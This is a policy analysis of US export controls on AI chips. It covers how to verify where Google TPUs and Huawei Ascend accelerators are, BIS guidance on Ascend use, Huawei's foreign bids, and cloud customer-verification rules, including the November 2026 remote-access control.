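One way to verify a certificate is to compare it with records from companies that don't help run the data center. Suppose TSMC's records show that it made 100,000 TPUs of one type, and Google certifies that it has installed 92,000, keeps 5,000 as spares and has destroyed 2,000. The other 1,000 are unaccounted for. BIS could get TSMC's count by requiring it to report on approved designers, which the foundry rule does not now do. The comparison would have to cover Google's chips worldwide, including those in the United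 States, because a count of only exported chips could miss any that left the country unrecorded.

Inspectors could check the second number with a random sample. If 1 percent of the chips on a list were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. If only 0.1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same odds. Attestation would help here too, because inspectors could confirm a chip's identity without opening the server to read a serial number.

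With these two checks, certification seems good enough for chips in a hyperscaler's own data centers. Diversion is unlikely there, and a location function would probably find fewer missing chips than an audit that costs the same. Without the checks, BIS would be relying on the company's reputation. The case for certification is also much weaker once the designer no longer has the chips.

### TPUs in other companies' data centers

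Google began delivering TPUs to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports that Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent, Alphabet, did not name the buyers. She said Google had received little revenue from these orders so far and expected more in 2027.

Google had nearly 100 TPU customers by November, according to Amin Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026). They included AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. The count includes cloud rental customers, so the number with TPUs in their own buildings may be much smaller. The variety of customers matters for oversight because universities were among the routes by which Nvidia GPUs reached China.

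Even a small share of TPU production could provide a lot of computing power. If outside buyers had received 5 percent of the TPUs that Josh You estimates Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, they would have had about 40,000 chips, with the computing power of 100,000 H100s.

Meta, a large American company with no cloud customers as of early 2026, is one of the less worrying buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta now runs AI models in production on TPUs, using new software that works directly with PyTorch, the framework that Meta created and much of the AI industry uses. Earlier versions relied on Google's framework, JAX. The change makes TPUs easier for lawful buyers to adopt, but it also removes one obstacle to using a stolen TPU. A smuggler would still need compatible servers and networking.

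Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027 (Hale, 2026, *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*). Google will then be the designer, Oracle the operator and a third company the user. As an American company, Oracle could certify its chips and qualify for the exclusion in the five countries. But Google might not know who was renting them, and Oracle would depend on Google for the keys and firmware. The same questions arise with Crux AI, another reseller of TPU compute. A regulator would have to establish which company has custody of the chips.

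An advantage of this separation is that Google could use a location check to test what Oracle said about its chips, and BIS could compare the two companies' records. Google could make location verification a condition of sale, as Nvidia has done for neoclouds outside the United States. The 8tx would be a sensible place to start, because it already has an identity check and Google says select customers will be able to install it in their own data centers. The longer Google waits, the more TPUs it will have sold without that condition.

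Amazon has been more cautious with Trainium. Its AI Factories, announced in December 2025, put Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in a customer's data center. The customer supplies the building and power, but Amazon still runs the equipment. Amazon could therefore notice a missing chip and might be able to certify the rest, although it would depend on the customer for some physical security. It would lose that control if it began selling Trainium servers outright.

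### Chips from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA chips raise the same questions as TPUs that stay with Google. TechRadar reports that Microsoft is moving to make its own chips its main AI hardware, so Maia may soon matter more. OpenAI is developing an accelerator with Broadcom, but it rents most of the computing power it uses. If it places its chips in partners' data centers, OpenAI would control the design while another company held the chips. A location check could then test the partner's account of where the chips are, much as it would with a TPU at Oracle.

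## Huawei Ascend and other chips whose designers will not cooperate

Google and Amazon would probably obey a US law on chip security even if they disliked it. Huawei would not, and the US government has almost no way to force it to comply. Nvidia needs US permission for many of its foreign sales, and Google could lose its place on BIS's list of approved designers. Huawei has been under US sanctions since 2019, so BIS has already carried out its main threat against the company.

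Chip-level mechanisms cannot be added through the foundry either. Huawei's current foundry, SMIC, answers to the Chinese government, and even TSMC could not have added a location function to the dies it unknowingly made for Huawei.

If American engineers wrote firmware with a location function for the Ascend 910C, the chip would probably accept it only with Huawei's signature. A landmark server would also need Huawei's record of the chips' public keys. If Huawei offered its own location function to reassure a foreign buyer, the buyer would have to trust Huawei not to put the same key into two devices. Google could cheat in the same way, but American prosecutors can charge Google's executives and subpoena its records.

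The same obstacles apply to Cambricon and to the chips that Alibaba and ByteDance are designing for themselves.

### Warning people not to use Ascend chips

BIS cannot change the chips, so it has tried to scare off the people who might use them. In May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies around the world that using an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could break American law. The argument has four steps:

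1. These chips are powerful enough for 3A090. Huawei probably designed them with American software, or the foundry made them with equipment derived from American technology, or both. The foreign direct product rule would then bring them under the EAR.
2. Huawei would have needed a license to send its design files to the foundry, and the foundry would have needed one to send back the finished chips. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List could also have required a license.
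3. Unless BIS granted these licenses, someone probably broke the law while making the chip.
4. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance, transport or service an item while knowing of such a violation.

The last step depends on how export law defines knowledge. Peter Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that the law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. By announcing that a violation was highly probable, BIS gave the whole industry that awareness, so buyers can no longer claim they didn't know. BIS had already done this with Russia by publishing a list of aircraft that had flown there in apparent violation of its rules. Anyone who then serviced a listed plane risked a penalty.

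The three named chips are only examples. The presumption covers any 3A090 chip from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, so it should also cover Huawei's newer 950 series. BIS told buyers to confirm with the supplier that the necessary authorizations exist, but Huawei probably cannot show that they do. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test it or take it apart.

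In meetings with industry groups, BIS officials went further than the document. Lichtenbaum reports that they would object to a company exporting any part that someone else will build into a server with a Chinese 3A090 chip, and would treat updating software that supports the chip as servicing it. He considers the legal basis unclear. That objection is fair, because a company that sells a network card to a server maker is not using or servicing an Ascend in any ordinary sense. The consequences are clearer for cloud companies. The law firm Hughes Hubbard advises that those wanting to comply with US controls would generally have to stop using such chips in their data centers.

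### The change of wording and China's response

BIS's first announcement referred to the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world". *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025) reports that the agency removed that phrase within days and presented the announcement as a warning about risks. China's commerce ministry replied that the substance had not changed, according to *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (CGTN, 2025). The ministry was right, because the guidance still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad" and its legal argument does not depend on the deleted phrase.

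A ministry spokesperson also warned that anyone who helped enforce the American measure would risk breaking Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, 2025). A year later, China used similar powers in another dispute. On May 2, 2026, it issued the first order under its 2021 blocking rules (Debevoise, *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations*, 2026). The order forbade people and companies in China, including foreign companies' subsidiaries, from complying with US sanctions on five oil refineries. If the ministry issued such an order for Ascend chips, an American company's subsidiary in Shanghai would have to break either American or Chinese law.

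BIS appears not to have penalized anyone for using an Ascend chip. Its recent cases over Chinese chips are against companies that supplied the chipmakers. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, found that almost all of the cases it reviewed involved shipments to SMIC. The largest was a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, and its South Korean subsidiary. In June 2026, BIS announced that the German company Bosch would pay $36 million over shipments to Huawei.

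The warning could still deter foreign buyers, because the possible penalties include loss of export privileges. Losing access to American goods would hurt a telecom company much more than losing its Ascend chips. The warning has had little visible effect inside China, where Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have all bought Chinese accelerators in large numbers and BIS has no practical way to stop them.

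### How good the chips are and how many China makes

Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950, Huawei's most powerful chip, at roughly half the performance of an H100. If that refers to peak arithmetic, its TPP is about 7,900, well above the 3A090 threshold. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR version between the H100 and H200 and cites an estimate that it is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, but that estimate uses 4-bit numbers, which the H20 does not support natively. Epoch AI's lower figure is the better guide for adding up computing power across different chips.

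Peak figures can overstate the performance of the older Ascends as well. The 910C's peak speed for 16-bit operations is about 80 percent of an H100's, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that it performs only 60 percent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Weak software probably explains part of the gap. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

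Huawei compensates by connecting many chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips across twelve racks and performs about 300,000 trillion operations per second. Tom's Hardware reports that the system draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system. That may be acceptable to a Chinese cloud company with plenty of electricity, but it is a bigger drawback for a buyer in a country where power is expensive.

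Supply is the larger problem. Epoch AI's estimate of about 800,000 Ascends for 2025 is uncertain, and it identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck since then. It expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but this does little for customers if there isn't enough memory. Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

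Cambricon is much smaller. Epoch AI's figures imply about 110,000 of its chips in 2025. That estimate is probably more reliable than the one for Huawei, because Epoch AI bases it on Cambricon's annual report, which discloses how many units the company made and sold across all its products. Alibaba has its own chip unit, T-Head. Tencent backs the chipmaker Enflame, though Tencent's largest domestic supplier is Huawei.

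Chinese chips are taking over their home market. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Forecasts of the domestic share range from the research firm TrendForce's projection of about half of the high-end market in 2026 to the 90 percent in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Market share is a poor measure of production, though, because Chinese designers would have nearly the whole market if Nvidia sold nothing in China, even if they made no more chips than before.

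### The foreign bids of 2026

Ascend chips would be a bigger problem for oversight if they spread to countries where American rules now cover most accelerators. Huawei tried to sell a couple of thousand of them in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025 and completed no deal. In 2026 it had three more prospects:

| Place | What Huawei would provide | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Ascend 910Cs for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) | under evaluation in September, with nothing signed |
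| Egypt | 2,008 Ascend chips for government data centers | a bid in late August, with a US counter-bid in preparation |
| Latin America | the newest Ascends, inside Huawei's own cloud | under study in June, with no timeline |

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Ascend chips would power the country's AI program, but her office then retracted the remark. Huawei told Lim that it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia. Malaysia is again considering Huawei chips, this time for a project that has a budget and a manager, the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The government had not announced a supplier or the number of chips by September 8, Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*.

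If Malaysia goes ahead, it will be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. It would also test the BIS guidance, since the 910C is on the list. No government has yet openly defied the warning (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports*). BIS would have to either penalize a friendly country's telecom company or publicly reveal that it is unwilling to do so.

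More is known about Egypt's case because reporters saw documents. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*, reports that Huawei offered 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training and 600 chips for running models, which could be either 950s or the older 910Bs. Huawei planned to complete the build in 12 months. The US State Department responded by trying to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

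At half an H100 each, the 2,008 chips would provide about as much computing power as 1,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is more than 600 times that amount. The sale would matter mainly because it would show that Huawei can supply a foreign customer.

In Latin America, Huawei may not sell its Ascend chips at all. Mark Chen, who runs its cloud business there, confirmed that the company is studying whether to use them for its own cloud services (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Huawei would then design, own and operate the chips, as Google does with a TPU in Finland. Chen gave no date and said the 950 family was in the early stages of deployment even in China.

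### Would tracked chips drive buyers to Huawei?

Opponents of location checks fear that foreign buyers could turn to Huawei to avoid tracked chips. The US would then lose sales and know less about where computing power is. This concern is worth taking seriously because something similar has happened in China.

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, its GPU for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act, but the bill alone had given Beijing grounds to question an American product in public, and a law might give it stronger grounds.

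However, Beijing has also been pushing Chinese companies toward domestic chips to reduce their dependence on the United States, and a security scare about the H20 helps with that whether or not the chip can be tracked. It is therefore hard to tell how much Beijing discouraged H20 purchases out of fear of tracking and how much as industrial policy.

The companies' own behavior is better evidence. They changed their plans because they lost access to Nvidia's better chips, not because they might be tracked. More than a year after the summons, Tencent still planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Chinese AI developers had also been renting Nvidia GPUs in foreign data centers, where the US government could more easily find them. Tencent began considering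 moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers only after Washington restricted that remote access in November 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts.

The companies are still waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the new rule before deciding how much to move. AsiaOne reports that domestic factories cannot meet the demand and that Chinese cloud providers expect to spend less on AI overall. If Chinese chips were a good substitute, the providers would shift their spending to them instead of reducing it.

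There is less evidence outside China. One person familiar with the Malaysian government's discussions said it regards the choice as purely commercial, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, though Malaysia wants more control over national data and could well dislike a chip that must respond to a foreign server. Malaysia is also considering the older 910C, since Huawei makes the 950 only in limited numbers. Availability seems to have affected that choice at least as much as politics.

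By a rough calculation, Huawei could take few sales from American designers for now. The five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If 18 percent of those went to countries other than the United States and China, in line with Epoch AI's customs estimate, those countries received about 810,000. Huawei shipped 132,000 in total. If it had exported a tenth of them, it would have supplied less than 2 percent of what those countries bought, and its customers in China would have waited longer for chips.

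For a smuggler who wants an untracked accelerator, a used Nvidia H100 is an easier option than an Ascend. Millions of Nvidia GPUs were already outside the United States before any tracking law, and they run the software that most developers know. An honest company that switched to Ascends to avoid a location check would get a slower chip and face legal risk under General Prohibition 10.

The risk that location checks on today's chips will drive buyers to Huawei looks small. The argument that chip-level mechanisms push buyers to Huawei could become much stronger if Huawei solves its memory shortage, or if Washington moves from location checks to functions that can switch a chip off, which foreign governments have better reasons to fear.

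### What outsiders can check without Huawei

A regulator doesn't need the designer's help to learn something about where Ascend chips are. The available checks differ mainly in whose permission they require:

| Check | Who has to agree | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | nobody, for images | that a large data center exists, and its approximate capacity | cannot identify the chips or their users |
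| Tender and customs records | the buyer or host country, unless someone leaks them | how many chips a buyer ordered | misses secret purchases |
| Declared inventory | the owner | how many chips the owner admits to having | the owner can leave some out |
| On-site inspection | the owner and the host country | whether the declared chips are there that day | someone can move them afterward |
| Sealed device beside the chips | the owner and usually both governments | whether a server has moved or someone has opened it | works only at declared sites |

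Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites because they need substations and rows of cooling equipment. An analyst can use these to estimate a site's power supply, then divide by the power each chip needs to find the maximum number of chips. Suppose a site can supply 100 megawatts and each Ascend takes 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site can run at most about 67,000 Ascends, or 33,000 H100-equivalents at half an H100 each. With more efficient Nvidia chips, the same site could have several times that computing power. The analyst therefore also needs to know which chips are inside, which satellite images don't show.

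Satellite estimates can also be well off, as Epoch AI found when Amazon announced its actual number of Trainium2 chips. No such announcement exists to correct the estimate for Huawei's data center at Horinger. Satellites are useful for spotting a very large undeclared site, but not for noticing that 2,000 chips are missing.

Paper records can be more precise for small deals. The tender documents for Egypt showed the number of chips, their type and their purpose before Huawei had shipped any. Governments that buy accelerators for national projects usually leave more budgets and contracts to examine than a private company that wants to conceal its purchases.

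Inspectors could count Ascends in a Malaysian data center as easily as Nvidia GPUs, if the owner let them in. They could compare serial numbers with the purchase contract and check a random sample of servers. Without Huawei's record of keys, they could not use a digital signature to confirm that a chip was genuine. But they could time the chip on a demanding calculation, which would expose a dummy or a much weaker chip.

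BIS could offer the owner a reason to agree. In its guidance, BIS threatens people who use Ascends without authorization, but it could grant authorization to a foreign operator that declares its chips and accepts inspections. Washington would learn more about those chips than it does by threatening their users. However, it would also be endorsing Huawei's foreign sales, which the guidance was meant to discourage. The US government would have to decide whether knowing where Ascends are matters more than keeping countries from buying them.

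With the owner's consent, inspectors could seal servers and put a separate device beside them to answer location pings or record network traffic. The device would have its own key, so Huawei would not have to supply one. If someone removed an Ascend chip, the inspectors would find the broken seal on their next visit.

### Could China require its own mechanisms?

Beijing has the authority over Huawei that Washington lacks. It could order Huawei and Cambricon to put a unique key and a location function into every new accelerator, and order SMIC not to manufacture designs without them. It might do so to keep scarce chips in the country, or to check whether companies are using subsidized chips as promised. The complaint about the H20 concerned access by a foreign power, so it would not stop Beijing from requiring a similar function under its own control.

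The United States would learn nothing from such a system unless China shared the results, and even then would have little reason to believe them. China would be equally suspicious of reports from American chips. An agreement would therefore have to let each country check the other without trusting the other's chip designers.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty offers a precedent from arms control. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. For AI chips, inspectors could count accelerators as they left the packaging plants, then compare the totals with what each country declared in its data centers. This is more practical than searching every server room because few plants can package such chips. If the totals did not match, inspectors would know that some chips were missing and could use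 satellites to help look for a large hidden site.

A harder question is who would build any devices placed in the data centers. One solution is for the two countries to agree on an open design and let each test the other's work. Suppose China delivers 100 devices, and American inspectors take apart 50 chosen at random and install the rest. If China had tampered with five of the 100, the inspectors would have about a 97 percent chance of taking apart at least one of those five. This works only if taking a device apart would reveal the tampering. A change to a few transistors could be very hard to find, so the device should be as simple as possible.

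Such an agreement would not require Huawei to hand over its firmware keys, but China would have to admit foreign inspectors to sites that may also do military work. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, by Epoch AI's customs estimate, so it would have to declare far more. China might accept in return for looser export controls, but the United States would then give up some of the advantage those controls were meant to protect. Google and Amazon would also have to accept devices partly designed by Chinese engineers in data centers that hold their customers' data.

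## Verifying cloud customers whatever chips the provider runs

A cloud company can find out who its customers are without help from Huawei, Google or any other chip designer. Customer verification is therefore the main alternative to chip-level mechanisms when a designer refuses to cooperate or would only be vouching for itself. Identity checks work the same way on any chip, but a provider has to know the chips to measure how much computing power a customer uses, so customer verification is not as chip-neutral as its supporters often assume. The American rule that took effect in November 2026 also applies only where certain chips are present.

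### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a company in Dublin wants to rent 1,000 accelerators for three months. A provider with a full verification duty would do the following:

1. Identify the customer and whoever ultimately owns it.
2. Screen those names against government lists and check whether any of the countries involved are restricted.
3. Measure how much computing power the customer uses.
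4. Report the customer, or apply for a license, if its use passes a threshold.
5. Repeat the checks when the customer's ownership or use changes.

The most detailed American model for the first step is BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for US cloud providers. It would have required providers to collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, and means and source of payment, and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. Providers would also have had to identify every beneficial owner, meaning any individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. If an investor owned 60 percent of a holding company that owned half of the Dublin company, the investor's indirect share would be 30 percent, so the provider would have to trace ownership through the holding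 company to identify that person. If five investors each owned 20 percent, the provider would not have to identify any of them unless one had substantial control.

The November 2026 rule instead uses a test based on where the customer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters. If a Chinese citizen personally owned the Dublin company, the 25 percent test would identify the owner, but the headquarters test might not count the company as Chinese. If its parent were a Shenzhen company with thousands of small shareholders, the headquarters test would count it as Chinese, but the 25 percent test might not identify any owner. A careful provider would collect the information for both tests.

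None of this requires knowing what chips the customer will use. The provider can run the same identity check and screening, and recheck ownership in the same way, for a TPU, an Ascend or a server with no accelerator. The third step does depend on the hardware, as do the parts of the fourth and fifth steps that rely on its result.

### Measuring use on different chips

The number of operations that a customer performs is:

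operations = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the customer's software achieves. The provider knows from its billing records how many chips the customer used and for how long. The chip's designer publishes the peak speed, but that speed depends on how many bits the software uses for each number. Utilization can vary widely with the software.

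Take a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. The table shows what a provider would see if the customer trained this model on 4,000 chips at 40 percent utilization:

| Chip and number format | Peak operations per second, in trillions | Chip-hours | Days on 4,000 chips |
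|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16 bits | 989 | 4.2 million | 44 |
| H100, 8 bits | 1,979 | 2.1 million | 22 |
| Trainium3, 16 bits | about 670 | 6.2 million | 65 |
| Trainium3, 8 bits | 2,520 | 1.7 million | 17 |

The run is the same in every row, but the chip-hours differ almost fourfold. A reporting threshold of 2 million chip-hours would catch all but the fastest of the four versions. A threshold in operations would treat all four alike, but the provider would have to convert chip-hours into operations, which is easy to get wrong. If Amazon saw 1.7 million Trainium3 hours and assumed 16-bit arithmetic, it would estimate only about a quarter of the true total.

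Utilization adds more uncertainty. At 16 bits, 4.2 million H100 hours come to 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations at 30 percent utilization and 7.5 × 10²⁴ at 50 percent. A provider could avoid undercounting by assuming the fastest number format and full utilization. For the 16-bit H100 run, that gives 3 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the real figure. The provider would then miss very few large runs but would report many customers well below the threshold.

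A regulator can avoid most of this by measuring capacity instead of operations. TPP, the measure in the export rules, is a chip's peak speed times the bit length, so the provider can multiply it by the number of chips a customer rents without knowing the number format or the utilization. But TPP leaves out time, so a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a day has the same total TPP as one that rents them for a year and does 365 times as much computing.

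### The 2024 proposal

BIS published its proposal in January 2024, mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Reports on AI training were a later addition. The proposal applied to any US company offering "Infrastructure as a Service", meaning processing, storage or networks that customers rent to run their own software. It covered free trials and both shared and whole machines. The definition did not mention accelerators or performance, so Amazon would have had the same duty to verify a customer's identity for a Trainium server as for one hosting a small website.

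Providers would have collected information from all customers but verified only foreign customers and those with foreign beneficial owners. Each provider could have chosen its own method, with or without documents, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would have had to decide in advance when to refuse an account, when to allow access during verification, and when to close an account it couldn't verify. A provider that sold through a foreign reseller would have had to make the reseller run the same checks, and stop working with any reseller that did not fix serious problems within 30 days.

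Under BIS's plan, providers would also have had to describe how they required customers to report new owners after opening an account, and how they kept checking what customers told them. Every year, providers would have had to certify that their program was up to date and record how often they had failed to verify a customer. They would have had to keep identity records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account.

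The proposal's AI reports would have covered foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have reported the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The Commerce Department would have set the technical conditions separately, possibly including a threshold for the computing power used in training. Such a threshold would have been the only part of the proposal that required providers to account for differences between chips.

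Whether the proposal applied depended instead on the provider's nationality. It would not have covered a Finnish cloud company, whoever rented its Nvidia GPUs. BIS also specified that a US provider's foreign subsidiaries did not count as US providers. If Amazon's customers in Europe contracted with a European subsidiary, the identity checks might not have applied to many of them, even though Amazon owned the chips.

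BIS has apparently never finalized the proposal. FR Tracker's entry for *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) listed no final rule in early 2026. The proposal was based on two executive orders, one from January 2021 and one from October 2023. The government repealed the second in January 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The AI training reports came from that order, so they have lost their original basis. The identity checks came mainly from the 2021 order, so a future administration could probably revive them more easily.

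### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's access over a network to any item under US export jurisdiction, including chips, software and technology, if Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The customer must be in a different location from the item, but the item does not have to be shipped abroad. Commerce could therefore regulate a Chinese company's remote use of H100s in Texas, which ordinary export rules do not cover.

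The rule would apply regardless of the provider's nationality. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS could bring cases against both US and non-US parties. A TPU in Finland would be covered because it is subject to the EAR. An Ascend in Mexico would be covered only if BIS is right that Huawei's chips are subject to the EAR, and even then BIS would have little power to enforce the rule there.

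The bill gives Commerce a power but does not require providers to check their customers. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, argues that closing the cloud loophole requires know-your-customer controls. The House-passed text does not mention these controls, so Commerce would have to add them through regulation.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate without a vote. This time two Republican and two Democratic senators have sponsored a Senate version, and Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass the bill by unanimous consent. By mid-2026, though, it was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's summary, *Remote Access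 Security Act*. Leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the defense bill, including the AI Overwatch Act. The Remote Access Security Act's chances may now depend on whether senators think the AI Overwatch Act and the November rule already do enough about remote access.

### The control on data centers from November 2026

BIS had already tied customer checks to particular chips in a rule of January 15, 2026, on exports of advanced chips to China. One condition is that the company receiving the chips will use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese cloud company that bought H200s under this rule would have to check who used them, but would have no such duty for any Ascends it also ran.

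The November rule extends this approach to data centers outside China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, its legal design has to work around BIS's position, held since 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export. In similar opinions about software, BIS reasoned that nothing leaves the country if a foreigner uses a program on an American server without downloading any code. In 2025, BIS warned that renting out advanced chips for AI training could still require a license if it helped Chinese military intelligence or weapons programs.

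The new control, at 15 CFR 744.24, regulates the chip and still does not define rental as an export. Anyone who exports or reexports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, needs a license if they know that a data center will use it to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The control covers chips in 3A090, 4A090 and the related ".z" categories, but not separately sold high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c).

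A change in how a data center uses its chips can also require a license. Suppose a Dublin cloud company lawfully imports 2,000 H100s for European customers and later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers such a change even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original export. The Dublin company would need a license even though the chips had not moved. This is a large change from earlier export rules, which a provider had to satisfy only at delivery.

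The license requirement also gives providers and their suppliers a reason to verify customers. Export law defines knowledge broadly, so a server maker that suspects a cloud company of serving large Chinese customers cannot avoid asking. The cloud company has to know each customer's ultimate parent and how many chips each customer uses. Even a provider that never intends to serve a Chinese company needs some of this information to show that it isn't serving one.

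### How many chips reach the threshold

Dividing 12,000,000 by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips at the threshold:

| Chip | Number of chips at the threshold | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 760 | 95 servers with eight GPUs each |
| Google TPU v7 | about 325 | 3.5 percent of a full group of 9,216 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 1,120 | 1.5 times as many as H100s |
| Amazon Trainium3 | about 600 | about half as many as Trainium2s |
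| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 940 to 1,000 | between two and three CloudMatrix 384 systems |

The Ascend row shows only the result of the arithmetic. Whether the rule applies to Ascends depends on BIS's disputed claim that they are subject to American law.

For AI training, 760 H100s is a small number. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, they would need more than a year to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese company using one site below the 760-H100 threshold could fine-tune existing models or run them for customers, but it could not train a leading model in a reasonable time. As chips get faster, fewer will be needed to reach the 760-H100 threshold. About 240 of Google's TPU 8t chips already reach it.

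Splitting the work among several sites may not help, because BIS adds up "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Two buildings that train one model together would almost certainly count, but ten unrelated providers that each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company might not. The company could easily run finished models on those 7,000 GPUs, although training one model across ten separate networks would be slow.

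It is less clear how to count several customers at one site. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering computing power for "companies", while *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity". If two Chinese customers rented 500 H100s each, the site would exceed the threshold on the first reading but not necessarily on the second. A cautious provider would add the two customers' chips together. Companies can ask BIS to clarify this in comments on the rule, which are due by January 19, 2027.

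Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. According to the rule, those that don't may "face future export restrictions." That threat is serious for a neocloud that wants next year's Nvidia chips, but weaker for a data center that has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable. A company fighting the rule could quote supporters of the Remote Access Security Act such as FDD Action, which argued as recently as June that BIS had no authority to require licenses for remote access.

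### Is customer verification chip-neutral?

Neither American approach covers every provider and every chip:

| | 2024 proposal | Remote Access Security Act | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it depends on | the provider is a US company | the item is under US jurisdiction | the chip is in a controlled category |
| Ordinary servers without accelerators | covered | possible, if Commerce finds a serious risk | not covered |
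| Foreign cloud company with H100s | not covered | possible | covered |
| US cloud company renting out H100s in Texas | covered | possible | probably not covered |
| What the provider has to do | verify foreign customers and report some AI training | whatever Commerce requires | get a license above the threshold |
| Status in December 2026 | apparently never finalized | passed the House | in force, open for comment |

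The November rule treats chip designers alike, counting a TPU or an H100 in proportion to its TPP. But it covers only data centers that contain controlled chips. Nvidia's H20 falls just below the 3A090 limits, so a data center with only H20s would apparently not be covered however many it had, even though 5,000 of them have a combined TPP of nearly 12 million. This gap matters because the H20's fast memory makes it useful for running models.

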